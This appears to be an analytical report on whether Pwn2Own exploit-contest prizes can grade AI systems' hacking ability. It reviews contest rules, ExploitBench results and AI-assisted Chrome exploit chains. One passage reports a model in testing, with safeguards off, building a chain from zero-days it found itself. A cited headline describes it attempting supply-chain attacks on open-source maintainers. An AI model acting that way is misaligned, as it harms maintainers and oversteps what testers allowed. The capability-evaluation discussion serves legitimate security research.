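This table shows some of the prizes in ZDI's rules for Berlin and Ireland. An attack on Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, starts inside a virtual machine and has to take control of the physical computer running it. In a local escalation, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and needs only the last step of the chain, through the kernel.

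| 2026 contest | Target and goal | Prize | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Chrome, renderer only | $75,000 | 7.5 |
| Berlin | Chrome, with Windows kernel escalation | $125,000 | 12.5 |
| Berlin | Chrome, with sandbox escape | $175,000 | 17.5 |
| Berlin | Safari, renderer only | $75,000 | 7.5 |
| Berlin | Safari, with sandbox escape | $125,000 | 12.5 |
| Berlin | Safari, with macOS kernel escalation | $175,000 | 17.5 |
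| Berlin | Firefox, renderer only | $50,000 | 5 |
| Berlin | Firefox, with either way out | $100,000 | 10 |
| Berlin | Windows 11, local escalation | $30,000 | 3 |
| Berlin | Hyper-V | $250,000 | 25 |
| Ireland | Galaxy S26, remote attack | $50,000 | 5 |
| Ireland | Pixel 10 or iPhone 17, remote attack | $300,000 | 30 |

The points that decide the overall winner are always the listed prize divided by $10,000, so they don't provide a separate measure of difficulty. The Berlin rules list Nvidia's Container Toolkit at $40,000 and 4 points. By the time Childs published the schedule, the prize had risen to $50,000 and the points to 5.

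Testers should ignore the sums ZDI actually pays because they depend heavily on the order of the draw. In Berlin, a Viettel Cyber Security team broke into Windows 11 in the fifth round and received the full 3 points but only $7,500, a quarter of the listed prize. In Ireland, three teams broke into the Pixel 10 and received $300,000, $150,000 and $112,500, according to KultureGeek's *Le Pixel 10 et le Galaxy S26 compromis*.

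The payments for the Galaxy S26 are even stranger, because the team with more new flaws got less money. Cybernews reported that Viettel's chain had one new flaw and three that Samsung already knew about, while Ikotas Labs' had three new flaws and one known one. Viettel got $31,250 and Ikotas got $11,000, according to Tamindir's *Hackerlar Galaxy S26'yı 3 Günde 7 Kez Ele Geçirdi*. Viettel probably got more because it went first.

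### The case for using prices as grades

ZDI publishes its prices more than two months before each contest, so nobody can choose the grades to flatter a particular AI system after seeing what it can do. (ZDI does reserve the right to change the rules without notice, so a tester should save a dated copy.)

Prizes also rise with each barrier, and some of the increases make technical sense. ZDI pays $30,000 for a Windows kernel exploit that starts from an ordinary user account, and adds $50,000 to the Chrome prize for one that starts inside the renderer. The kernel exploit should be harder from the renderer because the sandbox blocks access to much of the kernel, leaving an attacker fewer places to look for a usable flaw.

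The best argument that prize money measures difficulty is that ZDI loses out if it sets the prize wrong. It needs a small number of experts to spend weeks or months on a target and then hand over what they found. If it offers too little, nobody enters, and if it offers too much, it wastes money. A benchmark author loses nothing by wrongly labeling a task "hard". ZDI has also been buying flaws since 2005, so it presumably has a good idea of what it must pay to get one.

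A team that cares only about money will work on a target if *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* is the prize and *C* is the cost of the work. If it expects a 50% chance of winning the $250,000 Hyper-V prize, it should be willing to spend up to $125,000. So when a team enters, the prize is a rough upper limit on what it expected the work to cost, but the expected cost could have been much lower, even as little as an afternoon's work.

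### What else affects a price

ZDI pays what a flaw is worth to it, which depends only partly on difficulty. Chrome has far more users than Firefox, so a Chrome flaw is worth more to a company that sells protection, even if both browsers are equally hard to attack. That alone could explain why the prize for exploiting Firefox's renderer is a third lower than the prize for Chrome's.

Sponsorship may also affect prizes. Childs thanked Meta as the partner of the 2025 Ireland contest and the storage makers Synology and QNAP as co-sponsors, and products from all three companies were among the targets. That year ZDI offered $1,000,000 for an attack on Meta's WhatsApp that needed no action from the victim. Nobody won it, and in 2026 the prize for running code on a phone through such an attack was $300,000. The 70% cut probably doesn't mean that WhatsApp became that much easier to attack in a year.

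The Berlin rules exclude employees of Amazon Web Services as well as Trend Micro's own, which suggests that Amazon had some role in the contest. Amazon develops Firecracker, software that isolates customers' programs from one another. ZDI offered $100,000 for breaking out of Firecracker, compared with $60,000 for containerd or Docker Engine, two other container products. Firecracker may well be harder to break out of, but we can't tell from the prize alone how much of the extra $40,000 is for difficulty.

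ZDI also competes with other buyers. Google pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome chain, while the contest pays $175,000. Anintent, an anonymous blog, argues that contest prices for the hardest targets have fallen behind the grey market, where brokers and governments buy exploits to use them rather than to get the bugs fixed. It cites no broker's price list, so this is only a plausible guess. But Ikotas said before the Ireland contest that it wanted to show that a Japanese company could meet the growing demand for remote phone analysis in criminal investigations. A company with customers like that may value an exploit at much more than ZDI would pay.

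Publicity, by contrast, lets ZDI pay less. After receiving its $11,000, Ikotas wrote that the joy of showing its skill on a world stage was "even greater". New categories are also a problem, because when ZDI added health and wellness devices in 2026 at $20,000 each, it had no earlier contest results to help it choose that figure.

A sandbox escape adds more to the prize than a kernel escalation in Chrome and Edge, less in Safari, and the same amount in Firefox. These differences may partly reflect difficulty, since ZDI also pays twice as much for a local escalation on macOS as on Windows. But ZDI doesn't explain its prize amounts, so a tester can't assume that the higher-paid way out of the sandbox is harder.

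### Prices compared with results

The two Android phones in Ireland are the clearest test because the Pixel 10 prize was six times the Galaxy S26 prize. Dotekomanie counted seven successful attempts out of seven on the Galaxy and three out of four on the Pixel.

That order matches the prices, but the evidence is very weak because only one of the eleven attempts failed. If the phones were equally hard to exploit and every attempt was equally likely to be the one that failed, there would be a 4 in 11 chance (36%) that the failure was on a Pixel. The 95% confidence interval for the Galaxy's success rate (59% to 100%) also lies almost entirely within the Pixel's (19% to 99%).

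The number of attempts may be more informative than the success rate. More teams attacked the Galaxy for a sixth of the money, which makes sense if they thought it was much easier. Six of the seven Galaxy chains included at least one flaw that Samsung, ZDI or an earlier contestant already knew about, which also suggests it was easier. The pattern was similar in Berlin, where 41 of the 49 entries were for prizes of $50,000 or less. So prize money does seem to reflect difficulty to some extent, at least when comparing very small prizes with very large ones.

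Ikotas's chief executive said before the contest that one flaw allowed his team to run code on both phones with a single email. If so, the same discovery could have counted toward a $50,000 prize or a $300,000 one, depending on which phone the team attacked. Tamindir points out that nobody has confirmed the claim. By 9 October neither ZDI nor Ikotas had revealed how the attack on stage began.

In Berlin, the $175,000 full-chain browser entry worked, while none of the renderer-only entries, which carried smaller prizes, did. A full chain is still no easier than a renderer exploit alone, because it includes one. Contestants choose what to enter and when, so their success rates can't be used to measure difficulty or to check whether prize money does.

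### Prizes that nobody tried to win

In Berlin, nobody entered against Hyper-V or against Chrome at any of its three levels. In Ireland, no team registered for the iPhone 17.

It is tempting to treat these as the hardest targets of all. But a success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and zero divided by zero could be anything. There are many reasons why a target might have no entries:

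- Nobody could build an exploit.
- Somebody could have, but the prize wasn't worth the months of work.
- Somebody has an exploit and is using it, saving it or selling it elsewhere.
- An update broke the exploit before registration closed.
- The contest had no room for it, or the contestant had to choose between several.

The last reason matters in practice. ZDI turned away ggwhyp's Firefox chain in Berlin, and for Ireland it limited each contestant to five entries and the whole contest to 80. It also required contestants to have already earned at least $15,000 from ZDI, with up to ten exceptions. A team with six working exploits would have had to leave one out, probably the one with the smallest prize.

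Some targets with small prizes had no entries either. A comparison of the Berlin prize list with the schedule shows that nobody tried 13 of the 31 targets. One of these was Llama.cpp, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, which had a $40,000 prize. LM Studio, which does much the same job, had the same prize and drew three entries. The iPhone and the Pixel also had equal prizes, but one drew no entries while the other was hacked three times.

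If an AI system broke into Hyper-V, it would be wrong to announce that it had succeeded "where every human failed", because no human tried at the Berlin contest. The result could still be extremely impressive, but a judge would have to examine the exploit to decide that.

### Ladders that measure progress directly

Researchers have also built difficulty scales for AI systems. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a system gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The system receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. Every system gets three runs per flaw, and its best results count.

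ExploitBench checks for 16 abilities, grouped into five stages. The first two stages are reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. In the third, the system gains control over memory inside the V8 sandbox, an area within the renderer that confines V8's data. (The browser sandbox is a different barrier, which surrounds the whole renderer.) In the fourth, the system gains access to memory outside the V8 sandbox, and in the fifth, it runs code of its own choosing. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each of four systems took to each stage without prompting along the way.

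| Stage reached | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Controls memory inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Accesses memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a contest, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Haiku would all have failed to produce a working exploit. ExploitBench shows that Haiku rarely gets further than reaching the faulty code, while Gemini gets much further before stopping at the V8 sandbox. Developers who want early warning that a system is nearing a capability threshold need this detail.

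The scoring doesn't rely on anyone's opinion either. To check that a system can read memory, for example, the grading program hides a random number that the exploit must fetch. The exploit has to pass three rounds, each with a different number, whereas a Pwn2Own contestant needs only one success in three tries.

Higher figures appeared a month later. Brumley is also chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, which presented the benchmark at a trade show in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reported that Mythos averaged 9.90 out of 16 and reached the top stage on 21 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and reached it on two. But those counts match the fourth row of the table, so the article may have given results for the stage below the top one. Bugcrowd may also have presented newer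 runs. The article says that Mythos had occasional human "nudges", but in the paper a program sends these reminders automatically. They didn't help Mythos reach the top stage, since it ran its own code on 16 flaws with them and 18 without.

By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's new flagship model, had reported a score of 100% for Astra, leaving no room for higher scores. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that this score combines five attempts per flaw, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier results, which used three. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards for the test and warned that Astra may have seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

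OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the evaluation, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. This is more worrying than a perfect score, but it also means that the test no longer measures only work on known flaws.

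Even a perfect ExploitBench score wouldn't show that an AI can build a full exploit chain, because the exploits run in a version of V8's own test program and don't have to escape the browser's sandbox. The nearest contest equivalent is Chrome's renderer-only prize, but contestants for that prize must also find a new flaw. Brumley himself warned against extrapolating from V8 to other kinds of software, such as web applications.

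A third approach is to sort real systems by how difficult experts expect an attack to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does this with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges, of which Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These predictions could be wrong in the same way as prices can. But Irregular, which tests AI systems, can check them by running every model on every challenge and seeing whether the "hard" ones have lower success rates. ZDI can't check its prices this way because it can't make anyone attack a target such as Hyper-V.

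### Old prices and cheaper work

SEC-bench, another benchmark for AI agents, lists the reward someone received for the flaw in each of its V8 tasks alongside the cost of the AI agent's work. This makes it easy to see whether an attack would be profitable, but when labour costs fall, an attack can quickly become more profitable without becoming any easier.

The ExploitBench results show that Google's $10,000 reward is a poor estimate of what it now costs to build an exploit. The reward goes to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of the benchmark's flaws against the version of V8 then in use. Mythos cost an average of $204 per run, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws on which it ran its own code. Nobody could have collected the rewards for all 18, because the flaws are old and only the first submission for each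 is rewarded.

The reward is also the same for every flaw, despite large differences between them. Mythos succeeded in all three runs on one flaw, at a median cost of $43, but never got its own code to run on 23 others.

These figures cover only writing exploits, since the benchmark supplies the flaws. If AI systems make finding new flaws similarly cheap, contest prizes will have the same problem. If AI cut a team's costs to a tenth, a $25,000 prize would be enough to attract the team to a target that used to require $250,000. The software would be just as secure as before, but judged by the prize, it would look a tenth as hard to exploit.

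ZDI can adjust its prizes for the next contest, but multiplying all the old ones by a single factor wouldn't correct them, because AI probably won't make every target easier by the same amount. Anyone can read V8's source code, for example, while Hyper-V's is closed. Lee and Brumley found that the publicly available models did much better on flaws in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run, than on flaws in the part of V8 that compiles JavaScript as it runs. For Mythos, that difference largely disappeared. The order of difficulty therefore depends on the attacker, so prizes that ZDI set to attract human experts may rank the targets incorrectly for an AI system.

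### Which comparisons prices can support

Prize amounts are the most reliable guide to difficulty when they are for the same target at the same contest. Exploiting Chrome's renderer and escaping its sandbox is harder than exploiting the renderer alone, because the larger task includes the smaller one and both use the same version, settings and judges. An AI system that can do the larger task can therefore do the smaller one. Adding a kernel escalation to the renderer exploit also makes the task harder, but the prizes don't establish whether that is harder than adding a sandbox escape. A prize of $175,000 for the full chain and $75,000 for the renderer alone also doesn't mean that the full chain takes 2.3 times as much skill.

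When comparing targets, a prize is closer to an informed buyer's guess at difficulty. A sixfold difference, as between the Galaxy and the Pixel, is some evidence that one target is harder, but a difference between $40,000 and $60,000 is almost no evidence. Comparisons between years are less reliable because the software, the sponsors and the cost of the work all change, and a prize can change suddenly, as the WhatsApp prize did.

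A tester should therefore grade results by the barriers an exploit crosses. If the tester mentions the prize, they should also name the target and the contest. Another tester can try to reproduce "escaped Chrome's sandbox on the Berlin 2026 configuration," but "worth $175,000" doesn't identify what to reproduce.

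## Whether AI-built and AI-assisted entries are allowed

The 2026 Pwn2Own rules do not forbid exploits that an AI system helped write or wrote alone. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) rules for Berlin and Ireland set conditions for the finished exploit and the contestants. Neither set has a clause on how contestants may find flaws or write code, or requires them to disclose their tools. ZDI could still ask about AI in its registration questionnaire, and it can disqualify anyone who gives misleading information. It also writes new rules for each contest, so future rules could differ.

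The rules' many terms about AI cover attacks on AI products. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were targets at both contests. Contestants can't win by jailbreaking them (prompting a model to bypass its restrictions) unless the attack also crosses a security boundary. These terms don't stop a contestant from using Codex to look for flaws in Firefox or in Codex itself.

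In his post announcing the Berlin contest, Childs told contestants to "set aside your vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from plain-language requests), but he ended by looking forward to seeing their work "vibe coded or not". Both remarks are jokes and don't settle whether AI-assisted entries are allowed, but he doesn't sound as if he plans to reject them.

### Who can be a contestant

An AI system can't enter under its own name. Contestants must be adults, demonstrate the exploit in person, and register as an individual, a team or a company. They also need a Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) researcher account. ZDI's *Researcher Agreement* (2017) limits these accounts to people and organisations that can enter into binding contracts. It also prohibits using "any robot, spider, scraper, or other automated means" to access ZDI's website without written permission. Trend Micro wrote that clause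 before AI agents could fill in forms, but it would apply to an agent submitting its own exploit.

One requirement might limit AI-written text. Winners must submit a report in which excerpts of the faulty code have "contestant-authored" comments pointing out the flaw. A strict reading rules out AI-written comments, but the rules don't define the phrase, and ZDI may only want to stop contestants from submitting the vendor's code with the vendor's own comments. Even the strict reading applies only to the comments, not to the exploit. A cautious contestant can write the comments by hand, which is very little work compared with building a chain.

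An expert who uses AI tools can therefore enter like anyone else, whether the AI only tidied up the code or found every flaw in the chain. But in the researcher agreement, contestants promise that taking part doesn't conflict with any other agreement they have made. An expert who used an AI tool whose terms forbid this kind of work may have broken that promise.

A company that sells an AI hacking system can enter too. Zero Day Initiative's *Frequently asked questions* lists private labs and corporate security teams among those whose discoveries the programme accepts. The company must identify itself and gets only one registration, so it can't enter copies of its system as separate contestants. ZDI would still credit the company with the win even if its staff chose the targets, threw out bad results and repaired the exploit before the contest.

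The same rules would let an AI developer enter its own model, provided the developer isn't a sponsor. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) excludes sponsors' employees and members of their households. Berlin's exclusion list included Amazon Web Services because it co-sponsored that contest, as Childs confirmed in his announcement. In Ireland the exclusion applied only to Trend Micro and its affiliated businesses. ZDI's rules for a January 2026 contest also excluded Tesla's staff. If OpenAI sponsored a future contest, a similar clause would probably exclude its researchers.

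Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the 2026 exclusion lists, even though ZDI invited attacks on their products. Anthropic could in theory have entered a model that broke into OpenAI's Codex, and ZDI would then have passed the flaw to OpenAI. An Anthropic entry against its own Claude Code would have failed the novelty rule, because the vendor would already have known about the flaw.

A developer might have more trouble after winning, because ZDI then owns the exploit and the report. Under the researcher agreement, people who sell a flaw may not use the information further and may republish only the public advisory, without additions, unless Trend Micro agrees otherwise in writing. A developer would probably need permission to publish its model's full working or train a later model on it.

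Public-sector employees may take part only outside their official role, so a government institute that evaluates AI models couldn't officially enter.

### The rush before the Berlin deadline

The rules don't mention AI, but its use had a large effect on who got into the Berlin contest. Childs told Security Point Break that ZDI received close to 100 entries in the 72 hours before registration closed on 7 May. He called the increase in entries "the direct result" of researchers using AI tools to find bugs and to write the documents they needed to register. The final schedule had 49 entries.

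Childs was well placed to notice such a change, but he did not say how many entries involved AI. ZDI had also given people other reasons to enter by raising its browser prizes and expanding its single AI category into four. Childs said he had known that the AI targets would attract a lot of entries. His explanation is plausible, but nobody outside ZDI can tell how much of the increase came from AI tools and how much from the new targets.

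The 450% rise in submissions covers everything researchers sent to ZDI's bug-buying programme over the year, so it doesn't mean that contest entries, or the number of real flaws found, rose by that much. Childs said ZDI was using AI agents to sort cases and filter out poor ones, so that an analyst looked at 20 cases instead of 1,000. He may have meant those numbers only as an illustration, but if they are taken literally, 98% of submissions never reached an analyst.

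ZDI turned away people who said they had working exploits. Mozilla confirmed and fixed ggwhyp's Firefox flaws, so ggwhyp's claim is well supported. Others are harder to check. A group called xchglabs reportedly had 86 vulnerabilities ready in products including Docker and PyTorch, though it may not have had an exploit for each one that would work at the contest. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) describes a researcher called Ryotkak who spent three weeks trying to register before learning that the contest was full. Hackread also writes that ZDI closed registration early, on 7 May, but that was the deadline in the rules.

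The site AwesomeAgents.ai reported that ZDI refused more than 150 researchers, but Security Point Break had not verified that count. Close to 100 entries arrived in the final 72 hours. Even if each came from a different researcher and ZDI refused them all, about 50 more refused researchers must have applied earlier for the count to be right. Ryotkak's case suggests this is possible. The firmer figures, which are the late entries and the 49 entries on the schedule, show only that at least about 50 entries were refused or withdrawn.

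The Berlin rules set no maximum number of entries and no method for choosing among them. The 49 could have been the earliest to register, the most promising, or the ones from people ZDI already knew.

### The limits on entry in Ireland

ZDI's rules for the Ireland contest required contestants to have received $15,000 from earlier contests or the regular bug-buying programme. The rules allowed each contestant up to five entries and capped registrations at 80. Registration would close on 1 October, or sooner if all 80 places filled.

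It is unclear how many newcomers the exceptions could cover. In its announcement of 21 July, Zero Day Initiative promised room for up to ten new contestants, but the rules allow up to ten "entry registrations", and the rules prevail where the two differ. On a literal reading of the rules, two newcomers with five entries each could use up all ten places.

In the announcement, Childs attributes the limits to the "overwhelming amount of registrations and last-minute entries" in Berlin. He doesn't give AI as the reason, but two months earlier he had attributed the same rush to AI tools, so by his account AI use led indirectly to the limits. The limits don't prohibit AI use, since an established contestant could enter five AI-built exploits without breaking them.

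The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) listed more than 60 entries in its final schedule, so the cap of 80 may not have excluded anyone. The $15,000 requirement could have kept out more people, but the number of newcomers who applied, or decided not to, is not public. ZDI's FAQ calls Pwn2Own "invitation-based", which describes the Ireland contest better than the words "open to all" still in the contest's rules.

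For example, a start-up that finished an AI hacking system in July 2026 but had never sold a flaw to ZDI could have asked for one of the ten exceptions to enter it in Cork. Otherwise, it would have had to earn $15,000 through the regular programme, which has no limit on submissions. Four flaws at $4,000 each, the example value in ZDI's FAQ, would have been enough.

The start-up would have had 72 days between the announcement and the deadline. ZDI takes two weeks on average to respond, a few days to a few weeks to verify a flaw, and up to three weeks to pay. The start-up also couldn't have reused those four flaws in the contest. A strong AI system might have met these conditions, but a researcher who had already earned $15,000 could have used the same system and registered the same day.

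### Why the contestants are not a sample of what AI can do

Counting the winners who used AI would be a poor way to estimate its abilities, even if every contestant disclosed their tools, because the admission limits favour people who have already sold flaws to ZDI. When such a person wins with AI help, the result is evidence of what AI adds to an expert's work, but much weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the same tool or what an AI system could do alone.

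Some of the most capable AI systems may be missing from Pwn2Own. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had limited the availability of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber to prevent abuse, so many contestants probably couldn't use them. AI developers may prefer to report flaws straight to vendors, which makes those flaws ineligible. ZDI also can't accept researchers who live in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

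Those gaps make AI look weaker than it is. But contestants tend to register only entries they expect to work, which makes AI look stronger by hiding the targets on which their AI tools found nothing. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

The draw for turn order can also keep an AI-assisted exploit out of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that a researcher named Jia Jie prepared a Linux exploit with AI help for TyphoonPwn 2026, another exploitation contest. He drew the eighth of 11 slots, and the organisers closed the category after three winners. A count of AI-assisted wins at that contest would omit his exploit, whether or not it worked.

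### How other contests and reward programmes treat AI

Two other organisers that pay for exploits in real software take much the same approach as ZDI. One is Google, whose rules for kernelCTF, a standing reward programme for Linux kernel exploits, have no clause on AI. Contestants need no record of past payments, and they don't have to travel because they attack a server over the internet to retrieve a secret string. Google accepts exploits for known flaws as well as new ones. On its main target it pays a base reward of $21,337, plus $10,000 if the exploit works in at least 90% of runs.

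A newcomer could enter an AI system in kernelCTF much more easily than in Pwn2Own. Google also makes contestants publish their exploits before it pays them, so outsiders can examine the work. But a kernel exploit is only one part of a full browser chain. These kernelCTF rules date from when Linux 6.1 was the current long-term version, and Google may have changed some of them since. Still, *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026), by the security company Nebusec, credits several kernelCTF wins to the company's own pipeline built on language models, so Google doesn't seem to have refused such work.

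The security company Wiz ran Zeroday Cloud, a contest for exploits in software that cloud services depend on, in London in December 2025. Wiz's published answer on eligibility doesn't mention AI. Adults could enter alone or in teams of up to five, with one individual or team per company. Wiz excluded employees of its partners Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. It also excluded residents of certain countries, including China, so a Chinese AI company could not have sent its China-based researchers to demonstrate its model. Wiz's *Zero-Days in the Age of AI* (2025), published the week after the contest, mainly concludes that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws, so a later edition of the contest could well have a rule about AI.

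Several capture-the-flag competitions, in which players solve security puzzles set by the organisers, restrict AI. EverSec CTF's *Rules* let players use AI for help but not to solve challenges autonomously, and players must be able to explain their solutions if an organiser asks. This is close to the distinction between AI-assisted and AI-built entries. *The no-LLM policy* of LakeCTF bans generative AI altogether. LakeCTF's organisers argue that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers have ChatGPT solve a challenge in one go, and that challenge writers fear their effort will be wasted.

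The difference probably comes from what the organisers want. ZDI wants the flaw, which is just as useful to it whether a person or an AI found it. LakeCTF's organisers already know the answers to their puzzles and want people to enjoy working them out.

The security company Fluid Attacks runs one scoreboard that permits AI and another that prohibits it. Under its *Terms of engagement*, the top three on the AI-prohibited scoreboard had to attend a live interview on 28 September 2026 before receiving their prizes. A test of AI systems could use separate scoreboards for AI-built and AI-assisted exploits, but interviews would be less useful because the organizers would be trying to detect companies' hidden human help rather than hidden AI help. An engineer who can explain an exploit perfectly may have written it or may have studied what the AI wrote.

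Some year-round bug bounty programmes have responded to AI by demanding better evidence. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that one of Google's programmes for open-source software will no longer accept AI-generated submissions. In the statement it quotes, however, Google asks only for "higher-quality proof" that a flaw is real, so a researcher who used AI and can supply that proof may still be welcome. The Internet Bug Bounty, another such programme, went further and paused all new reports, according to SecurityWeek.

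Bugcrowd found that some security companies appeared to be sending it vague reports from several fake accounts, then using its decisions on which ones were valid to train their AI, which its terms prohibit. This practice would be hard to repeat at Pwn2Own, where a company gets one registration and has to show a working exploit in person. ZDI's regular programme is more exposed to it, since researchers can submit as many flaws as they like.

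## What AI-assisted exploit chains have achieved so far

The contest rules don't require teams to say how they built their exploits, so nearly everything known about AI's part comes from the teams. Outside Pwn2Own, researchers directing AI agents had built a complete chain against Chrome by the end of October 2026, and Google had paid them $250,000 for it. Anthropic claimed another, also outside Pwn2Own, built with much less human help.

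### AI-assisted wins on stage

DEVCORE, which won the Berlin contest overall, used AI for one of its two largest prizes and not for the other.

The first was for Microsoft Exchange, software that companies use to run their own email servers. Trend Micro describes a chain of three flaws that gave an attacker with low privileges full control of the server. ZDI paid the maximum of $200,000, which suggests that neither it nor Microsoft already knew about the flaws. According to DEVCORE's press release *Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind* (2026), the team found the Exchange vulnerability in one week "with AI as a supporting tool". On the targets where the team used AI, it did so to speed up code analysis and check trial exploits.

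The week followed years of Exchange research by the team's leader, Orange Tsai, and DEVCORE had already exploited Exchange at Pwn2Own in 2021. It is also unclear how much of the work was done in that week, since DEVCORE mentions one vulnerability and Trend Micro counts three. DEVCORE doesn't name the AI system or give its cost.

The other prize was $175,000 for escaping Edge's sandbox with four new logic bugs. ZDI judged that entry on stage too, and Microsoft released a patch within 24 hours of hearing the details. DEVCORE says its researchers did all of this work by hand, but it doesn't say how long the work took.

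Tsai's comments suggest that the difference between the mail server and browser results in May 2026 may reflect how teams choose what to look for, rather than what AI could do. He says that when every hacker is using AI to look for flaws, teams easily find the same ones, so DEVCORE concentrates on unusual types of flaw and on targets that nobody else attempts. Pwn2Own pays less for such collisions, which gives a strong team a good reason to search where AI tools don't. The Edge win is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system could have found those four bugs.

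At the Ireland contest, Xint, a security company whose business is AI and which is linked to the research firm Theori, received $150,000 for a remote attack on Google's Pixel 10, half the listed prize. ZDI judged the attack on a fully updated phone. The number of flaws it used, the time it took and its cost are not public. Xint doesn't seem to have published any account of what its AI did for this entry. Its staff may have used the AI for all of the work or none of it, so the company's business is not enough reason to count the win as an AI result.

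### Chrome chains with people in charge

XBOW, a start-up that sells AI-driven security testing, built the most complete chain that has been publicly described in detail. The chain targeted Chrome on Windows and used three flaws to cross both the V8 sandbox and the browser sandbox. It ended in Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the browser sandbox, and opened the Windows Calculator. Researchers customarily open Calculator to prove that they could have started any program.

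All three flaws were previously unknown, according to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Register. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) confirms that Google has fixed them. The fixes reached users in August and September, and ilSoftware.it reports that Chrome 153 and later are safe.

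Google also judged the exploit chain. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), XBOW's own account, reports that this was the first $250,000 full-chain reward under rules that Google introduced in April 2026. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid a researcher called Micky the same amount in 2025 for a single flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox. Micky put that exploit's success rate at 70–80%. At Pwn2Own, an exploit with that rate would have a 97–99% chance of working at least once in three independent attempts.

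A reward from Google is good evidence that a chain works, because Google has the source code, its engineers have to fix the flaws, and it has no reason to pay $250,000 for an exploit that doesn't work. But Google, like ZDI, judges the finished exploit and report, so the payment doesn't confirm how XBOW divided the work between its staff and its AI.

XBOW built the chain from 2 to 7 August 2026. Using saved logs, Dolan-Gavitt estimates that this cost about $40,000 in charges for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate excludes salaries and the value of what the team had learned from its first submission, which took two months. A competitor starting from nothing with the same budget and time might not get nearly as far.

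The company split the attack on Chrome into several AI searches that ran at once, each with a narrow goal: finding flaws in general, corrupting V8's memory, escaping the V8 sandbox, escaping the browser sandbox, and joining the parts. The agents read source code, tested ideas and developed the individual stages. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches that were going badly and decided which parts to combine. They also had backup routes ready, so they could replace one stage without rebuilding the others.

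This is clearly an AI-assisted chain by the definitions used here. According to Playtech, Dolan-Gavitt stressed how much human expertise and judgement had gone into it and thought it wrong to conclude that a model could repeat the attack without specialists.

Dolan-Gavitt says that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. That is 24 to 36 person-months, or roughly 500 to 750 working days. If ten people at XBOW had worked on all six days, they would have spent 60 working days, less than an eighth as many. The ten is only an illustration, and the six to nine months is one expert's estimate, but that estimate would have to be very wrong for the saving to disappear.

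The security company Calif worked more slowly and with fewer people. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five flaws against Chrome on Windows. The chain used three of the flaws to get past the V8 sandbox and take control of the renderer, and the other two to take over the GPU process, which handles graphics for the browser. That process has more privileges than the renderer but is still restricted, so Calif's chain stopped one barrier short of XBOW's.

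Calif found the flaws itself and collected $117,000 from Google's reward programme. It is unclear whether Google's staff ever ran all five flaws together as one chain. Three people worked on the exploit part-time with Gemini, Claude and Codex, from the first discovery in March 2026 to a reliable exploit in early June. Calif thinks the same work would once have taken a leading firm six months to a year full-time.

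To find flaws, Calif's team chose which information to give the AI, asked it for a shortlist of possible flaws and then argued over each candidate with it. They used no agents for this step, and they consider the choice of information decisive. The AI systems did most of the slow tuning that makes an exploit reliable. Claude also supplied a mathematical lemma about subtraction in computer arithmetic that solved a problem the team was stuck on.

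Calif left Claude alone to move the exploit from V8's test program into the real browser. Claude tried many strategies without finding the trick it needed, then solved the problem immediately after someone gave it a four-word hint. Whether this attempt would count as a success in a test therefore depends on whether the rules allow "minimal guidance".

Quang Luong, the researcher who found the flaws, had almost no background in browsers, so AI may let a security professional move into an unfamiliar speciality within months. His case is much weaker evidence that AI could do the same for someone with no security training, because Luong had two colleagues and knew how to tell a real flaw from a false one.

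XBOW took six days in August, while Calif took about three months in the spring. This difference does not by itself show that better AI models sped up the work, because XBOW ran many agents at once and had already spent two months on an earlier submission, while Calif's staff worked on their chain in their spare time. No team has attacked the same version of Chrome with both an older model and a newer one.

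These dates also help explain why nobody entered against Chrome in Berlin, even though at least one team could attack it that spring. Calif had working exploits for the renderer flaws in April, before registration closed on 7 May, but it had already reported the flaws to Google, so they would have counted as collisions at the contest. The prize for Chrome's renderer was $75,000, less than Google paid Calif for the five flaws.

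### Starting from a published fix

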